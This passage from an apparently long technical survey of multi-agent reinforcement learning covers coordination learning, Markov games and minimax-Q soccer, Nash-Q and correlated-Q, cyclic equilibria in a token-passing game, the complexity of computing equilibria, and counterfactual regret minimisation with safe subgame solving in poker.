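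The repaired method is still a series of one-shot games, but each state now includes part of the agents' shared history, which can make the number of states very large. Twenty separate forks with three conditions each have 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion, and each physical state needs a value for every combination. If one convention covers all 20 forks, three conditions are enough. Boutilier's 1999 paper illustrates this kind of reduction under the name "mechanism generalisation". A shared convention also makes early failures more worthwhile, because one match settles every fork.

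### When the payoffs are unknown too

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier went on to study agents that must learn the payoffs and the effects of their actions while they learn to coordinate. Most earlier work on such teams was about whether the agents eventually reach the best equilibrium, but Chalkiadakis and Boutilier counted the payoff the agents lose while learning.

Their Bayesian agent keeps probabilities for the possible rules of the game and the possible strategies of its partner. It adds these beliefs, and any history it needs to predict the partner, to the physical state. The value of an action then includes its immediate payoff, the information it provides, and its influence on the partner's later actions. An exact solution is usually infeasible, so they tried two approximations. The lookahead version calculates how the next result would change the agent's beliefs, then treats the updated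 beliefs as fixed. The sampling version draws five possible models of the game, solves each, and gives a bonus to actions if learning their true value might change the agent's decision.

The first tests paired identical learners on the penalty game with k = −20 and payoffs that varied randomly around their usual averages. FMQ and two optimistic methods from Claus and Boutilier's study reached a best outcome in nearly all of 30 runs. With a discount of 0.95, the sampling version of the Bayesian learner did so in only 25 runs and the lookahead version in 14. Both Bayesian versions still collected much more discounted reward, because the optimistic learners incurred too many penalties before reaching a best outcome. WoLF-PHC, a general method that learns faster when it is doing badly, reached a best outcome in every run and also collected more reward than the optimistic learners. With a discount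 of 0.75 it beat the sampling version too, so avoiding heavy losses did not always require Bayesian reasoning.

With k = −100, the Bayesian agents settled on (b, b) in most runs, even when they began with good information about the payoffs. They were probably too cautious. If both agents knew the payoffs and each chose between a and c by coin toss until they matched, their expected return would be V = ½ × 200 + ½ × (−100 + 0.95V), or about 95, compared with 40 from playing (b, b) forever. Both approximations treat the partner's behaviour as fixed too soon, so they underestimate the value of a few more attempts.

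The second test was a game called Chain World, with five states in a row. The agents move forward only if both choose a. This earns them nothing until the last state, where it earns them 10. If both choose b, they get 2 at once and return to the start. If they choose differently, they stay where they are. The value of the first step therefore depends on coordination in all the later states. Choosing a in every state is best, but the sampling version learned this in only seven of 30 runs with a discount of 0.99 and three with 0.75. WoLF-PHC rarely even reached the last state.

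In the repeated game with the safe exit, each agent's action sometimes had the opposite effect. If this happens with probability 0.05, a planned match fails 9.5% of the time and is worth 8.1 on average, well above the safe 6. At about 0.11, it is worth roughly 6.1, so opting in and opting out are nearly equal. With the lower level of noise, the two methods reached the policy of opting in and matching in the following numbers of runs out of 30:

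| Learner | Discount 0.99 | Discount 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling version | 18 | 15 |
| WoLF-PHC | 1 | 17 |

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier call this policy optimal, and it is for agents that have already coordinated. But each round takes at least two steps, so a discount of 0.75 per step is at most 0.56 per round, which is below the per-round threshold of 0.75 for agents that coordinate by tossing coins. In some of the runs counted as failures at this discount, the agents may therefore have sensibly opted out.

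### Paying to coordinate

The robots in these examples lose some payoff to failed attempts before they coordinate. They could instead give up some payoff for a message. In the example of the two routes, a message that guarantees a match makes the risky route worth 10. If the robots have only one try, they would otherwise take the safe route for 6, so the message is worth up to 4. If they can keep trying, they already expect 9.1, so the message is worth only 0.9.

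In *When Should Agents Coordinate in Differentiable Sequential Decision Problems?*, Probine, Low and colleagues (2026) ask when deciding jointly is worth the extra effort for a team. Their robots share one cost function and know it completely. When the robots coordinate, they look for a joint plan that no small joint change would improve; otherwise, they settle into a Nash equilibrium.

The simplest case has two robots on a line that want to be far apart but dislike moving. Robot 1 chooses a position x and robot 2 a position y, and their cost is

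½(x² + y²) + exp(−((x − y)/1.5)²).

If both robots stay at 0, the cost is 1.0. Neither gains by moving alone, because the effort adds more to the cost than the extra distance removes. If they move about 0.57 in opposite directions, the cost falls to 0.886. There are two such solutions, since either robot can go left.

The difference shows up in the curvature of the cost at (0, 0), given by its table of second derivatives, or Hessian:

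| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| **x** | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| **y** | 0.89 | 0.11 |

The diagonal entries are positive, so checking each robot's decision separately shows only that the cost rises when either robot moves alone. But when both move the same small distance in opposite directions, the curvature is 0.11 + 0.11 − 2 × 0.89 = −1.56, so the cost falls.

For longer tasks, Probine and colleagues let the team choose the time steps at which to coordinate. A random search first looks for plans at which small changes have no first-order effect on the cost, and keeps those where neither robot gains by a small change of its own plan. For each interval S of time steps, the method then averages the cost f(S) of the plans that also pass the joint curvature test for the decisions in S. Finally, it picks the probability p(S) of coordinating on each interval by minimising

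Σ [|S| · (p(S) − q(S))² + p(S) · f(S)],

where |S| is the number of steps in the interval and q(S) is the probability that the team would be coordinated there without any effort.

With six time steps, the robots in the bad plans swap places for no benefit. Coordinating at steps 4 and 5 rules out the bad plan that the search found, so the method puts most of the probability on short intervals that contain both steps. With ten steps, the bad plans are more varied, and the team accepts the penalty for coordinating from step 3 to step 8. These results come from a toy problem and depend on treating all the plans found for an interval as equally likely. The random search may also miss some plans.

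Probine and colleagues also give an example with three time steps in which the robots are coordinated on every pair of steps but not on all three. Their plan has a cost of 0. If both robots change their decisions by one unit at any two of the steps, the cost rises by 0.8, but if they do so at all three, it falls by 1.2. A designer who checked the plan two steps at a time would miss this improvement.

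## Grid soccer and a game of keeping or sending

Boutilier's robots needed only one number for each state because they received the same payoffs. One number is also enough for two opponents in a zero-sum game, since one loses whatever the other gains. Agents whose interests partly agree and partly conflict need a number each, and dividing their encounter into one-shot games can then fail. The division works in a small soccer game but fails in a game with only two states and two actions in each.

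### One value for each state

Lloyd Shapley introduced Markov games in *Stochastic Games* (1953). Solan and Vieille's *Stochastic games* (2015) describes his model as the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley studied two players with opposed payoffs and assumed that the game has some chance of stopping after every step, which has the same effect as discounting.

Suppose an attacker with a ball tries to get past a defender. The attacker goes left or right while the defender guards left or right. If the attacker picks the unguarded side, it scores 1 and the game ends. If it meets the defender on the right, it loses the ball and the game ends with 0. If it meets the defender on the left, it keeps the ball and they try again, with a discount of 0.9. Let V be the value of having the ball. The attacker's payoffs in the state game are:

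| | Guard left | Guard right |
|---|---|---|
| **Go left** | 0.9V | 1 |
| **Go right** | 1 | 0 |

If the attacker goes left with probability p, it expects 0.9Vp + (1 − p) when the defender guards the left and p when the defender guards the right. Its maximin strategy makes these equal, so p = 1/(2 − 0.9V). The attacker's guaranteed payoff is then p, which must also be the value of having the ball:

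V = 1/(2 − 0.9V).

The only solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.76, so the attacker should go left 76% of the time. Someone who left out the continuation value would put 0 in the top left cell and conclude that the attacker should go left half the time. A defender that always guarded the right would then hold the attacker to 0.5.

Shapley's general equation has the same form. Let a be one player's action and b the other's. Then

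V(x) = val [ r(x, a, b) + γ Σ P(x′ | x, a, b) V(x′) ],

where the bracket gives the cells of the state game for x, and val is the maximin payoff of that table. Value iteration solves the equation, with val in place of the maximum that Boutilier's single controller used. In the example, a first guess of 0 leads to 0.5, 0.65, 0.70, 0.73 and so on towards 0.76.

*Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) gives the proof that this always works. If no cell of a table changes by more than d, its maximin payoff cannot change by more than d either, because a strategy that guaranteed v before still guarantees at least v − d. If two sets of guesses differ by at most d in every state, the tables they produce differ by at most γd, so the new guesses do too. Each pass shrinks this bound by a factor of γ, so every starting point leads to the same solution. Mathematicians call such an operation a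 contraction.

The solution also gives each player an optimal policy. A player that uses its maximin strategy in the current state game can expect at least V(x), counting the current payoff and the discounted value of the next state. This holds at every step and against any opponent, even one that remembers the whole history. So neither player needs to know more than the current state.

The discount is essential because without it the attacker has no best policy. An attacker that goes left with probability p below 1 can guarantee scoring with probability p, because a defender that always guards the left only delays the goal. Raising p improves this guarantee, but if p reaches 1, the defender can block the attacker forever. Littman (1994) explains more generally in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* that without discounting, it is often best to postpone risky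 actions indefinitely.

### Learning to play soccer on a grid

Littman wanted programs to learn such policies by playing, without knowing the rules in advance. He tested them on a soccer game played on a 4-by-5 grid. Two players stand on different squares, and one has the ball. Both choose at the same time to move north, south, east or west, or to stand still, and the game then carries out their moves in random order. A player that tries to enter the other's square stays where it is, and the other player gets the ball, so a player can defend well by standing where the attacker wants to go. Carrying the ball into the goal scores one point, and the players then return to their starting squares. The discount is 0.9.

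The players and the ball can be arranged in 20 × 19 × 2 = 760 ways, so there are 760 state games with 25 cells each. Littman proposed solving each state's table of Q-values as if it were independent of the others. Vidal wrote something similar nine years later, but Littman stated explicitly that the payoffs include future rewards.

The learning method, minimax-Q, estimates those payoffs from experience. Suppose the learner took action a in state x, the opponent took b, and the learner received r and arrived in state x′. It then does the following:

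1. It updates one cell: Q(x, a, b) ← (1 − α) Q(x, a, b) + α (r + γV(x′)), where α is the learning rate.
2. It solves a linear program for state x, looking for probabilities π(a) that make v as large as possible, subject to Σₐ π(a) Q(x, a, b) ≥ v for every action b of the opponent.
3. It sets V(x) to v and adopts π as its policy in state x.

Ordinary Q-learning ignores the opponent's action, as Claus and Boutilier's independent learners did. It sets V(x) to the highest estimate Q(x, a) and always treats the action with that estimate as best.

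Littman trained two players with each method, one against a random opponent and the other against a second learner of the same kind. Each trained for a million steps and took a random action 20% of the time. Littman then froze the four policies and tested them against a random player, a simple hand-written program, and a challenger. The challengers were new Q-learners, each trained to beat one of the frozen policies. These are the shares of decided games that each policy won:

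| Method and training partner | Random player | Hand-written program | Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, random | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, minimax-Q | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, random | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning, Q-learning | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0% |

Neither Q-learner scored a goal against its challenger. Q-learning produces deterministic policies, and in this game a defender that knows what the attacker will do can block it forever, just as anyone can beat an opponent that always plays rock. The attacker has to randomise, for instance between standing still and stepping south around the defender. A perfect minimax policy would have won at least half its decided games. The two learned minimax policies fell short because they had not converged after a million steps. The 76.3% against the hand-written program was luck, since that Q-learner's defence happened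 to suit that opponent perfectly.

The percentages leave out draws, which were common because each step had a 10% chance of ending the game in one. Goal difference gives a less one-sided picture. Over 100,000 steps, the two minimax policies conceded about 1,290 and 1,100 more goals than they scored against their challengers. The Q-learner trained against another Q-learner scored none but conceded only about 1,200, so it did about as well by this measure. The Q-learner trained against a random player conceded 5,500. The experiment is good evidence that Q-learning's attack was predictable, but weaker evidence that minimax-Q always gave the better result. Littman also reported only one of the three challengers trained against each policy.

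In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman describes later objections to the experiment. Some critics asked why a player should stop learning before the test, since one that keeps adapting may not need to randomise. Littman still thought it reasonable to want a finished policy that is hard to exploit. The original paper had also warned that an opponent could teach a continual learner bad habits and then exploit them. A more serious flaw is that an uncooperative training opponent may keep the learner away from much of the game, leaving it unprepared for the test. Brafman and Tennenholtz's later work on a method called R-Max avoids this problem by dropping the split between training and testing and counting every mistake the learner makes. R-Max assumes that unfamiliar states give the highest possible reward, which leads the learner to explore them.

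Littman had no proof in 1994 that minimax-Q converges, but he later found one with Csaba Szepesvári. Games with mixed interests, which the first paper had left for future work, turned out to be "really really really subtle".

### Replacing the maximin step

One can extend the method to agents with different payoffs by giving each agent its own Q-values. The first step of the update stays the same, but it is no longer clear what should replace the maximin payoff. The best-known proposal is Nash-Q, which Hu and Wellman first published in 1998 and described in full in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2003). It finds a Nash equilibrium of the current state game and uses each agent's payoff there as its continuation value.

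A state game may have several equilibria with different payoffs, so the agents must all select the same one. Even if they do, small changes in a table can change the equilibrium payoffs greatly. Hu and Wellman's 1998 proof relied on a lemma that the iteration is a contraction. *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* gives a counterexample to the lemma and adds stronger assumptions under which it holds. The 2003 article proves convergence if every state game that arises during learning meets certain restrictions. The state games in its two grid experiments violated these restrictions, but learning still converged consistently in one experiment.

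Greenwald and Hall's correlated-Q, also from 2003, replaces Nash equilibrium with correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a referee draws a joint action from a known distribution and tells each agent its own part, and no agent gains by disobeying. A traffic light does this for two drivers at a crossing. Correlated equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria because a linear program can find them. A game usually has many, so the method needs a rule for choosing one. The utilitarian rule chooses the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, while other rules favour the worst-off agent or one particular agent.

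In 2001, Littman proposed treating the other agent as either a friend, which helps to maximise one's payoff, or a foe, which tries to minimise it. This method always converges, but the resulting policies may be wrong if the other agent is neither.

### Keep or send

Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005), in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, constructed a very small game on which all these methods fail. One can picture it as two players with a token. At each step, the player holding the token either keeps it or sends it to the other player, who has nothing to decide until it arrives. The state is who holds the token, and both players always know it.

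| Action | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Next holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 keeps** | 1 | 0 | Player 1 |
| **Player 1 sends** | 0 | 3 | Player 2 |
| **Player 2 keeps** | 3 | 1 | Player 2 |
| **Player 2 sends** | 0 | 0 | Player 1 |

With a discount factor of ¾, keeping the token forever is worth 1 / (1 − ¾) = 4 to its holder, but each player would prefer the other to be generous.

No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because in every pair one player gains by switching. If player 1 always sends, player 2 gets 4 by keeping but about 5.1 by sending the token back every time, so it sends. If player 2 always sends, player 1 gets nothing by sending, so it keeps. If player 1 always keeps, player 2 gets nothing by sending, so it keeps too. If player 2 always keeps, player 1 can get ¾ × 12 = 9 by sending, so it sends.

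The players must therefore randomise if they are to use the same policy at every step. Let p be the probability that player 1 sends and q the probability that player 2 sends. Write V₁(2) for the value to player 1 when player 2 holds the token, and similarly for the rest. Player 1 randomises only if keeping and sending are equally good:

V₁(1) = 1 + ¾V₁(1), so V₁(1) = 4

V₁(1) = ¾V₁(2), so V₁(2) = 16/3.

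What player 1 gets while player 2 holds the token depends on q:

V₁(2) = (1 − q)(3 + ¾ × 16/3) + q(¾ × 4) = 7 − 4q.

Setting 7 − 4q equal to 16/3 gives q = 5/12. The same steps for player 2 give V₂(2) = 4 and V₂(1) = 16/3, and

V₂(1) = (1 − p)(¾ × 16/3) + p(3 + ¾ × 4) = 4 + 2p,

so p = 2/3.

This is the only stationary equilibrium, meaning one in which the policies never change over time. If player 1 randomises, q must be 5/12, so player 2 randomises too. Likewise, if player 2 randomises, so does player 1. The four cases above rule out an equilibrium in which neither randomises.

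The attacker in the soccer game randomises so that the defender can't predict its move. Here, only one player moves at a time and the other sees everything, so neither needs to be unpredictable. In a zero-sum game with alternating turns, each player has an optimal policy without randomness.

### Different games with the same tables

These are the Q-values at the equilibrium:

| Action | Player 1's Q-value | Player 2's Q-value |
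|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 keeps** | 4 | 4 |
| **Player 1 sends** | 4 | 6 |
| **Player 2 keeps** | 7 | 4 |
| **Player 2 sends** | 3 | 4 |

The first two rows are the complete state game for player 1's decision. Player 1 gets 4 either way, so every value of p is an equilibrium of that one-shot game. But player 1 has to send exactly two thirds of the time to keep player 2 indifferent between its own actions in a different state.

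Looking at both state games together doesn't recover the 2/3 either. A second version of the game changes four of the original payoffs. Player 1 gets 0.25 instead of 0 when it sends, and 3.25 instead of 3 when player 2 keeps. Player 2 gets 0.25 instead of 0 when player 1 keeps, and also when player 2 itself sends. Repeating the calculation shows that each player now sends with probability ½ and that this is again the only stationary equilibrium, yet all eight Q-values are the same as before.

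Zinkevich and colleagues prove that, for every game in a certain class, there is another game with the same Q-values and a different equilibrium. The class consists of games with two players who take turns, two states, at most two actions in each state, deterministic transitions, and no deterministic stationary equilibrium. A method that computes its final policy from the Q-values alone must therefore get at least one of the two games wrong.

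Knowing the value of each state as well as the Q-values would determine how often player 1 sends. Player 2's Q-values are 4 when player 1 keeps and 6 when it sends, and the state is worth 16/3 to player 2, so player 1 must send two thirds of the time. In the altered game the state is worth 5, so player 1 must send half the time. Zinkevich and colleagues mention keeping both Q-values and state values as a possible solution but do not pursue it.

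The game also shows why Shapley's proof doesn't carry over. If player 1's Q-value is 4.01 for keeping and 4 for sending, player 1 keeps, and player 2 gets 4. If the Q-value for keeping falls to 3.99, player 1 sends, and player 2 gets 6. A change of 0.02 in one agent's payoff changes the other's continuation value by 2. This cannot happen in a zero-sum game, because when one player is nearly indifferent between two outcomes, its opponent is too. It also cannot happen to a team that picks its best joint action, because the members share the payoff.

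Nash-Q and correlated-Q do not help here. Only one player chooses in each state, so both methods have that player take its action with the highest Q-value. Both players keep if they treat each other as foes and send if they treat each other as friends, and neither pair of choices is an equilibrium.

### Policies that follow a timetable

Value iteration on the original game, starting from zero, never settles down. After a few passes the players' choices start to repeat every five passes. Each pass adds one more step to the front of the game, so reading the passes in reverse gives a timetable of what to do:

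| Step | Player 1, if it has the token | Player 2, if it has the token | Value to player 1 as holder | Value to player 2 as holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keep | send | 6.12 | 4.66 |
| 2 | send | send | 6.82 | 4.71 |
| 3 | send | keep | 6.10 | 4.28 |
| 4 | keep | keep | 5.19 | 4.37 |
| 5 | keep | keep | 5.59 | 4.49 |

After step 5 the players return to step 1. At step 4, for example, player 1 gets 1 + ¾ × 5.59 = 5.19 by keeping the token and would get ¾ × 6.84 = 5.13 by sending it, where 6.84 is the value to player 1 when player 2 has the token at step 5. The same check at the other steps shows that neither player gains by departing from the timetable. At every step, the player holding the token has an expected payoff above 4, its expected payoff in the stationary equilibrium.

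Zinkevich and colleagues call this a cyclic equilibrium. They prove that, in every game their theorem covers, value iteration with the utilitarian rule finds one and never converges to the values of the stationary equilibrium. The timetable does not depend on what the other player has done, unlike a policy that rewards or punishes past behaviour. The players only have to agree on which step they are at.

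The token game can still be divided into one-shot games if each state includes the step number, just as Boutilier added the condition of the coordination mechanism to the state. The game then has ten states instead of two, and each has a single best action.

Timetables can become very long. In a talk also called *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich (2006) used a similar game in which each player either sends or quits, and quitting ends the game. The cycle had four steps with a discount of ⅔, eight with a discount of 0.9, and 693,149 with a discount of 0.999999. Nearly all of the longest cycle is a phase in which both players would send, so a program can store the timetable compactly, but the players would need a very reliable clock.

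To find out how often these problems arise, Zinkevich and colleagues generated turn-taking games with random payoffs and a discount of 0.75. They tested 1,000 games for each of 36 combinations of two to five states and two to ten actions. Value iteration reached a stationary equilibrium in most of them. Nearly half of the games where it failed had no deterministic stationary equilibrium, and in the rest one existed but the method missed it. Value iteration reached a cycle of at most 100 steps in 99.99% of games, counting a stationary result as a cycle of one step.

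Games with simultaneous moves were harder. In 26% of games with ten states and three actions per player, none of the eight selection rules tested led to a stationary equilibrium. The utilitarian rule still found a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time, although such an equilibrium generally needs a referee to coordinate the players' choices at each step. Real encounters don't have random payoffs, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often a designer would meet the problem, but they show that the token game is not an isolated case.

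### Whether equilibrium is the right target

In *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) reviewed this research and saw "quite a number of frustrating dead ends". Extensions of Q-learning had done well in zero-sum and common-payoff games, but less well in Markov games with mixed interests. They thought the field needed to define its goals more clearly, and objected to adopting equilibrium as the goal by default.

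One of their examples is this table, which two agents play repeatedly:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down strictly dominates Up. If agent 1 always plays Down, an agent 2 that learns will come to play Left, and their payoffs will be 2 and 1. But if agent 1 persistently plays Up, agent 2 will learn to play Right, and their payoffs will be 3 and 2. Agent 1 does better by playing the dominated action because it is teaching agent 2 as well as learning. A method that solves each round's table separately would never select Up.

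They also point to rock-paper-scissors tournaments, which equilibrium players do not win. The equilibrium is to choose each option with equal probability. Nobody can exploit this strategy, but it doesn't exploit anyone either. The soccer results are similar. The minimax policy and the Q-learner, both trained on random opponents, won nearly all their games against the random player, but in 100,000 steps the minimax policy completed 6,500 games and the Q-learner completed 11,300. The Q-learner's policy scored much faster against a bad defender, though it was useless against a good one.

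Shoham and colleagues still expected equilibria to have some use, especially when the stage game is simple and the agents repeat it many times. They noted that approximate equilibria had helped in writing poker programs. In *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, Stone (2007) replied that, from the perspective of artificial intelligence, multiagent learning covers more than game theory can usefully describe.

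### Stationary policies are hard to compute

A designer may still want a stationary equilibrium. As Deng, Li and colleagues explain in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* (2022), the policy is simple to store, past play matters only through the current state, and the equilibrium contains no empty threats. Fink proved in 1964 that every finite discounted game has a stationary equilibrium, but his proof does not give a fast way to find it.

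Computer scientists describe the difficulty with a class of problems called PPAD. Every problem in the class is certain to have a solution, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in all cases. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for the whole class. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a single two-player table is PPAD-hard, so finding one for a Markov game is also PPAD-hard in general. Deng and colleagues proved that finding an approximate stationary equilibrium of a Markov game is in PPAD, so in this sense linking many tables together makes the problem no harder than solving one.

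That leaves open whether the tables or the links between them cause the difficulty. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2023), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, separated the two by using a weaker kind of equilibrium, the coarse correlated equilibrium, which a linear program finds quickly for any single table. In this equilibrium, a referee draws a joint action, and no agent gains by deciding in advance to ignore the referee. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding even an approximate stationary version for a Markov game is PPAD-hard. The problem remains PPAD-hard with only two players who take turns and a discount of ½, if the equilibrium has to hold from every state.

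When the players take turns, each state is easy to solve on its own. Only one player acts, so it takes its best action and a referee has nothing to coordinate. All the difficulty must therefore come from the links between the states.

The proof by Daskalakis and colleagues builds a game that imitates an electronic circuit. In each state, one player chooses between two actions, and the probability of the second action represents a number between 0 and 1. They choose the payoffs and transitions so that, in equilibrium, groups of states perform simple operations on these numbers. The token game has the same basic mechanism, since player 1's probability of 2/3 is the value that makes player 2 indifferent between actions in another state. With enough states, finding the equilibrium means finding consistent values for a whole circuit.

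If the equilibrium only has to hold on average over the possible starting states, they prove that the problem is hard when the required accuracy increases with the number of states. For a fixed accuracy, their result depends on an unproved conjecture.

The problem is much easier if policies may change over time. One can cut the game off after enough steps that the rest hardly matters, then use backward induction, solving one small table for each state at each step. In the token game no payoff is above 3, so everything after the first 25 steps is worth at most 12 × 0.75²⁵, or about 0.009. Fifty comparisons therefore give policies from which neither player can gain as much as 0.01 by deviating. Value iteration makes the same comparisons, so most of the result repeats the five-step timetable. For simultaneous moves, one would solve each table for a coarse correlated equilibrium.

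Agents that don't know the rules also have to explore. SPoCMAR, an algorithm by Daskalakis and colleagues, learns such a time-dependent equilibrium. It works backwards from the last step, and in every state each agent tries actions and scores them by the immediate payoff plus the estimated value of what follows. Like R-Max, it adds a bonus for states the agents have rarely visited. It also stores policies that reach the states the agents already know. The number of games the agents must play grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, including the number of agents. Earlier methods either needed a number of games that grew exponentially with the number of agents or produced policies that depended on the history.

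The guarantee is far from practical, though, because the bound grows with the tenth power of the number of steps. For 25 steps, that factor alone is about 95 trillion. The agents can run SPoCMAR without a central controller or any messages, but they need a shared source of random numbers.

### Learning without seeing the other agent

More recent research has returned to zero-sum and common-payoff games to study how little the agents need to know. *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (2021) explains that results on learning a single repeated payoff table don't carry over directly. The agents' strategies also affect later payoffs, so the game at each state keeps changing while the agents learn it. The paper still gives a learning rule for two opponents with very little information and proves that it converges.

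*Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) covers both kinds of game with one method. The agents use the payoffs they receive to move roughly towards a best response, and the method does not assume which kind of game they are in. It provably reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium with two agents in zero-sum games, and with any number of agents in games where all receive the same payoff. The remaining error is proportional to how often the agents experiment.

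## A coin that only one player sees

In the Markov games above, every agent sees the current state. In poker, however, a player sees its own cards but not its opponent's, and two robots in different rooms may have different evidence about where their target is. Shapley's method always works for zero-sum games in which both players see the state, but encounters with such private information are harder to divide into stages, even when they are zero-sum.

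*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) demonstrates the difficulty with a game called Coin Toss. A fair coin is tossed, and only player 1 sees how it lands. Player 1 can either sell the coin or play on. Selling gives player 1 a payoff of 0.5 if the coin landed heads and −0.5 if it landed tails. If player 1 plays on, player 2 must guess how the coin landed, and player 1 gets −1 if the guess is right and 1 if it is wrong. Player 2's payoff is always the negative of player 1's.

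### One guess with two right answers

Let q be the probability that player 2 guesses heads. Player 1's expected payoffs are:

| Coin | Sell | Play on |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 0.5 | 1 − 2q |
| **Tails** | −0.5 | 2q − 1 |

If q is above ¼, player 1 should sell heads and play on with tails, for an average of ½ × (0.5 + 2q − 1) = q − ¼. If q is below ¼, it should play on with heads and sell tails, for an average of ½ × (1 − 2q − 0.5) = ¼ − q. In both cases player 1's average is the distance between q and ¼. Player 2 should therefore guess heads a quarter of the time, which holds player 1 to an average of zero. Player 2 cannot do better, because player 1 can average zero by always selling.

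If the two selling prices are swapped, so that heads sells for −0.5 and tails for 0.5, the same calculation gives player 1 an average payoff equal to the distance between q and ¾. Player 2 should therefore guess heads three quarters of the time. Its information, guesses and payoffs in the guessing stage are the same as before, but if it kept guessing heads a quarter of the time, it would now lose 0.5 per game on average.

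The right guess for player 2 depends on the price at which player 1 could have sold, even though the sale is no longer possible by the time player 2 guesses. Both that price and player 2's guesses affect which coins player 1 plays on with. Someone who looked only at the guessing stage would miss this, see a fair coin, and conclude that any guess is as good as any other.

Knowing the probability of heads at the guessing stage does not help either. In equilibrium, player 1 plays on equally often with heads and with tails, since otherwise player 2 could profit by guessing the more common side. The probability of heads is therefore 50% in both versions of the game. This leaves player 2 indifferent between its guesses, much as the players in the token game were between keeping and sending. The reason for choosing one particular mixture comes from a different stage.

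### Regret at each information set

One reply is to keep the whole game but split the work of solving it. Martin Zinkevich, who had also worked on the token game, did this with Michael Johanson, Michael Bowling and Carmelo Piccione in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007). Their method, counterfactual regret minimisation or CFR, plays the game against itself many times and keeps a separate score for every action at every information set:

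R(I, a) = Σₜ πₜ(I) · [vₜ(I, a) − vₜ(I)].

Here vₜ(I) is the player's expected payoff at information set I in round t, and vₜ(I, a) is what it would have been if the player had chosen action a there. The weight πₜ(I) is the probability that chance and the opponent would bring the player to I if the player always acted to reach it. The score R(I, a) is the player's total regret for not choosing a. In the next round, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its regret, counting negative regrets as zero. If no regret is positive, the player chooses each action with equal probability.

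Suppose both players of Coin Toss start by choosing evenly. Playing on is then worth zero with either coin, so player 1 regrets not always selling heads and not always playing on with tails. In round 2 it does both. Player 2 now faces only tails, regrets guessing heads, and guesses tails in round 3. That makes playing on with heads attractive again, and player 1 starts to regret selling heads. The strategies keep shifting back and forth, but player 2's average chance of guessing heads approaches ¼.

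Zinkevich and the others proved that a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of its positive regrets at the separate information sets. Each of these grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average strategies therefore approach an equilibrium, though their strategies in the final round may be far from one.

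CFR treats every information set as a small separate problem and repeatedly revises its solution to each. In each round, it passes the probabilities of reaching an information set down the tree and the values of what follows back up. The price of the coin affects player 2's problem through these probabilities, because it changes how often player 1 plays on. The memory it needs grows with the size of the tree, as it does for the sequence form.

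In 2015 Bowling and three colleagues used a faster variant, CFR+, to essentially solve heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Even a perfect opponent could win less than a thousandth of a big blind, the bet one player must make at the start of each hand, per hand against their strategy. That game has about 10¹³ decision points. The no-limit version, in which players choose how much to bet, has about 10¹⁶¹ according to Brown and Sandholm, far too many for repeated passes over the whole tree.

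### Carrying over what the opponent gave up

For such games, programs first solve a smaller version, called an abstraction, which treats similar hands or bets as identical. Brown and Sandholm call the resulting strategy the blueprint. When play reaches a particular stage, a program can solve that stage again in finer detail. Brown and Sandholm call this stage a subgame, but unlike Selten's subgames, it may begin at several positions that a player cannot tell apart.

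They illustrate the danger with a poor blueprint for Coin Toss. Player 1 plays on three quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. Player 2 guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits, which gives player 1 a payoff of 1. If player 1 knew this, it could sell heads for 0.5 and play on with tails for an expected 0.5, so player 2 would lose an average of 0.5 by following the blueprint.

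The most intuitive way to improve player 2's strategy is to assume that player 1 has followed the blueprint. Under that assumption, when player 1 plays on, the coin shows heads with probability 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 60%, so player 2 should always guess heads. But player 1 can respond by playing on only with tails, which wins it 0.75 on average and makes the new strategy worse for player 2 than the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm call this method unsafe subgame solving.

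Safe methods drop the assumption that player 1 followed the blueprint. They give player 1 an imaginary choice at the start of the subgame: it can enter, or it can take a fixed payoff instead. In the simplest method, Resolving, that payoff is what player 1 could get in the subgame against the blueprint, which is 0 with heads and 0.5 with tails. If player 2 can make both coins no better than this for player 1, it has done no harm. It needs

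1 − 2q ≤ 0 and 2q − 1 ≤ 0.5,

so any q from ½ to ¾ will do. The blueprint itself also passes, forfeits included, so Resolving may bring no improvement at all.

A method called Maxmargin goes further and makes the smaller of the two improvements as large as possible. The improvements are 2q − 1 with heads and 1.5 − 2q with tails, which are equal at q = ⅝. But this gives too much weight to heads. Lowering the value of playing on with heads from 0 to −0.25 makes no difference, because Player 1 would rather sell heads for 0.5 in either case.

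Brown and Sandholm's Reach method corrects for this. Player 1 gives up 0.5 by playing on with heads instead of selling, an amount Brown and Sandholm call a gift. Player 2 can let the value of playing on with heads rise by that amount without giving player 1 a reason to play on. Adding the gift to player 1's fixed payoff for heads and applying Maxmargin again gives q = ½.

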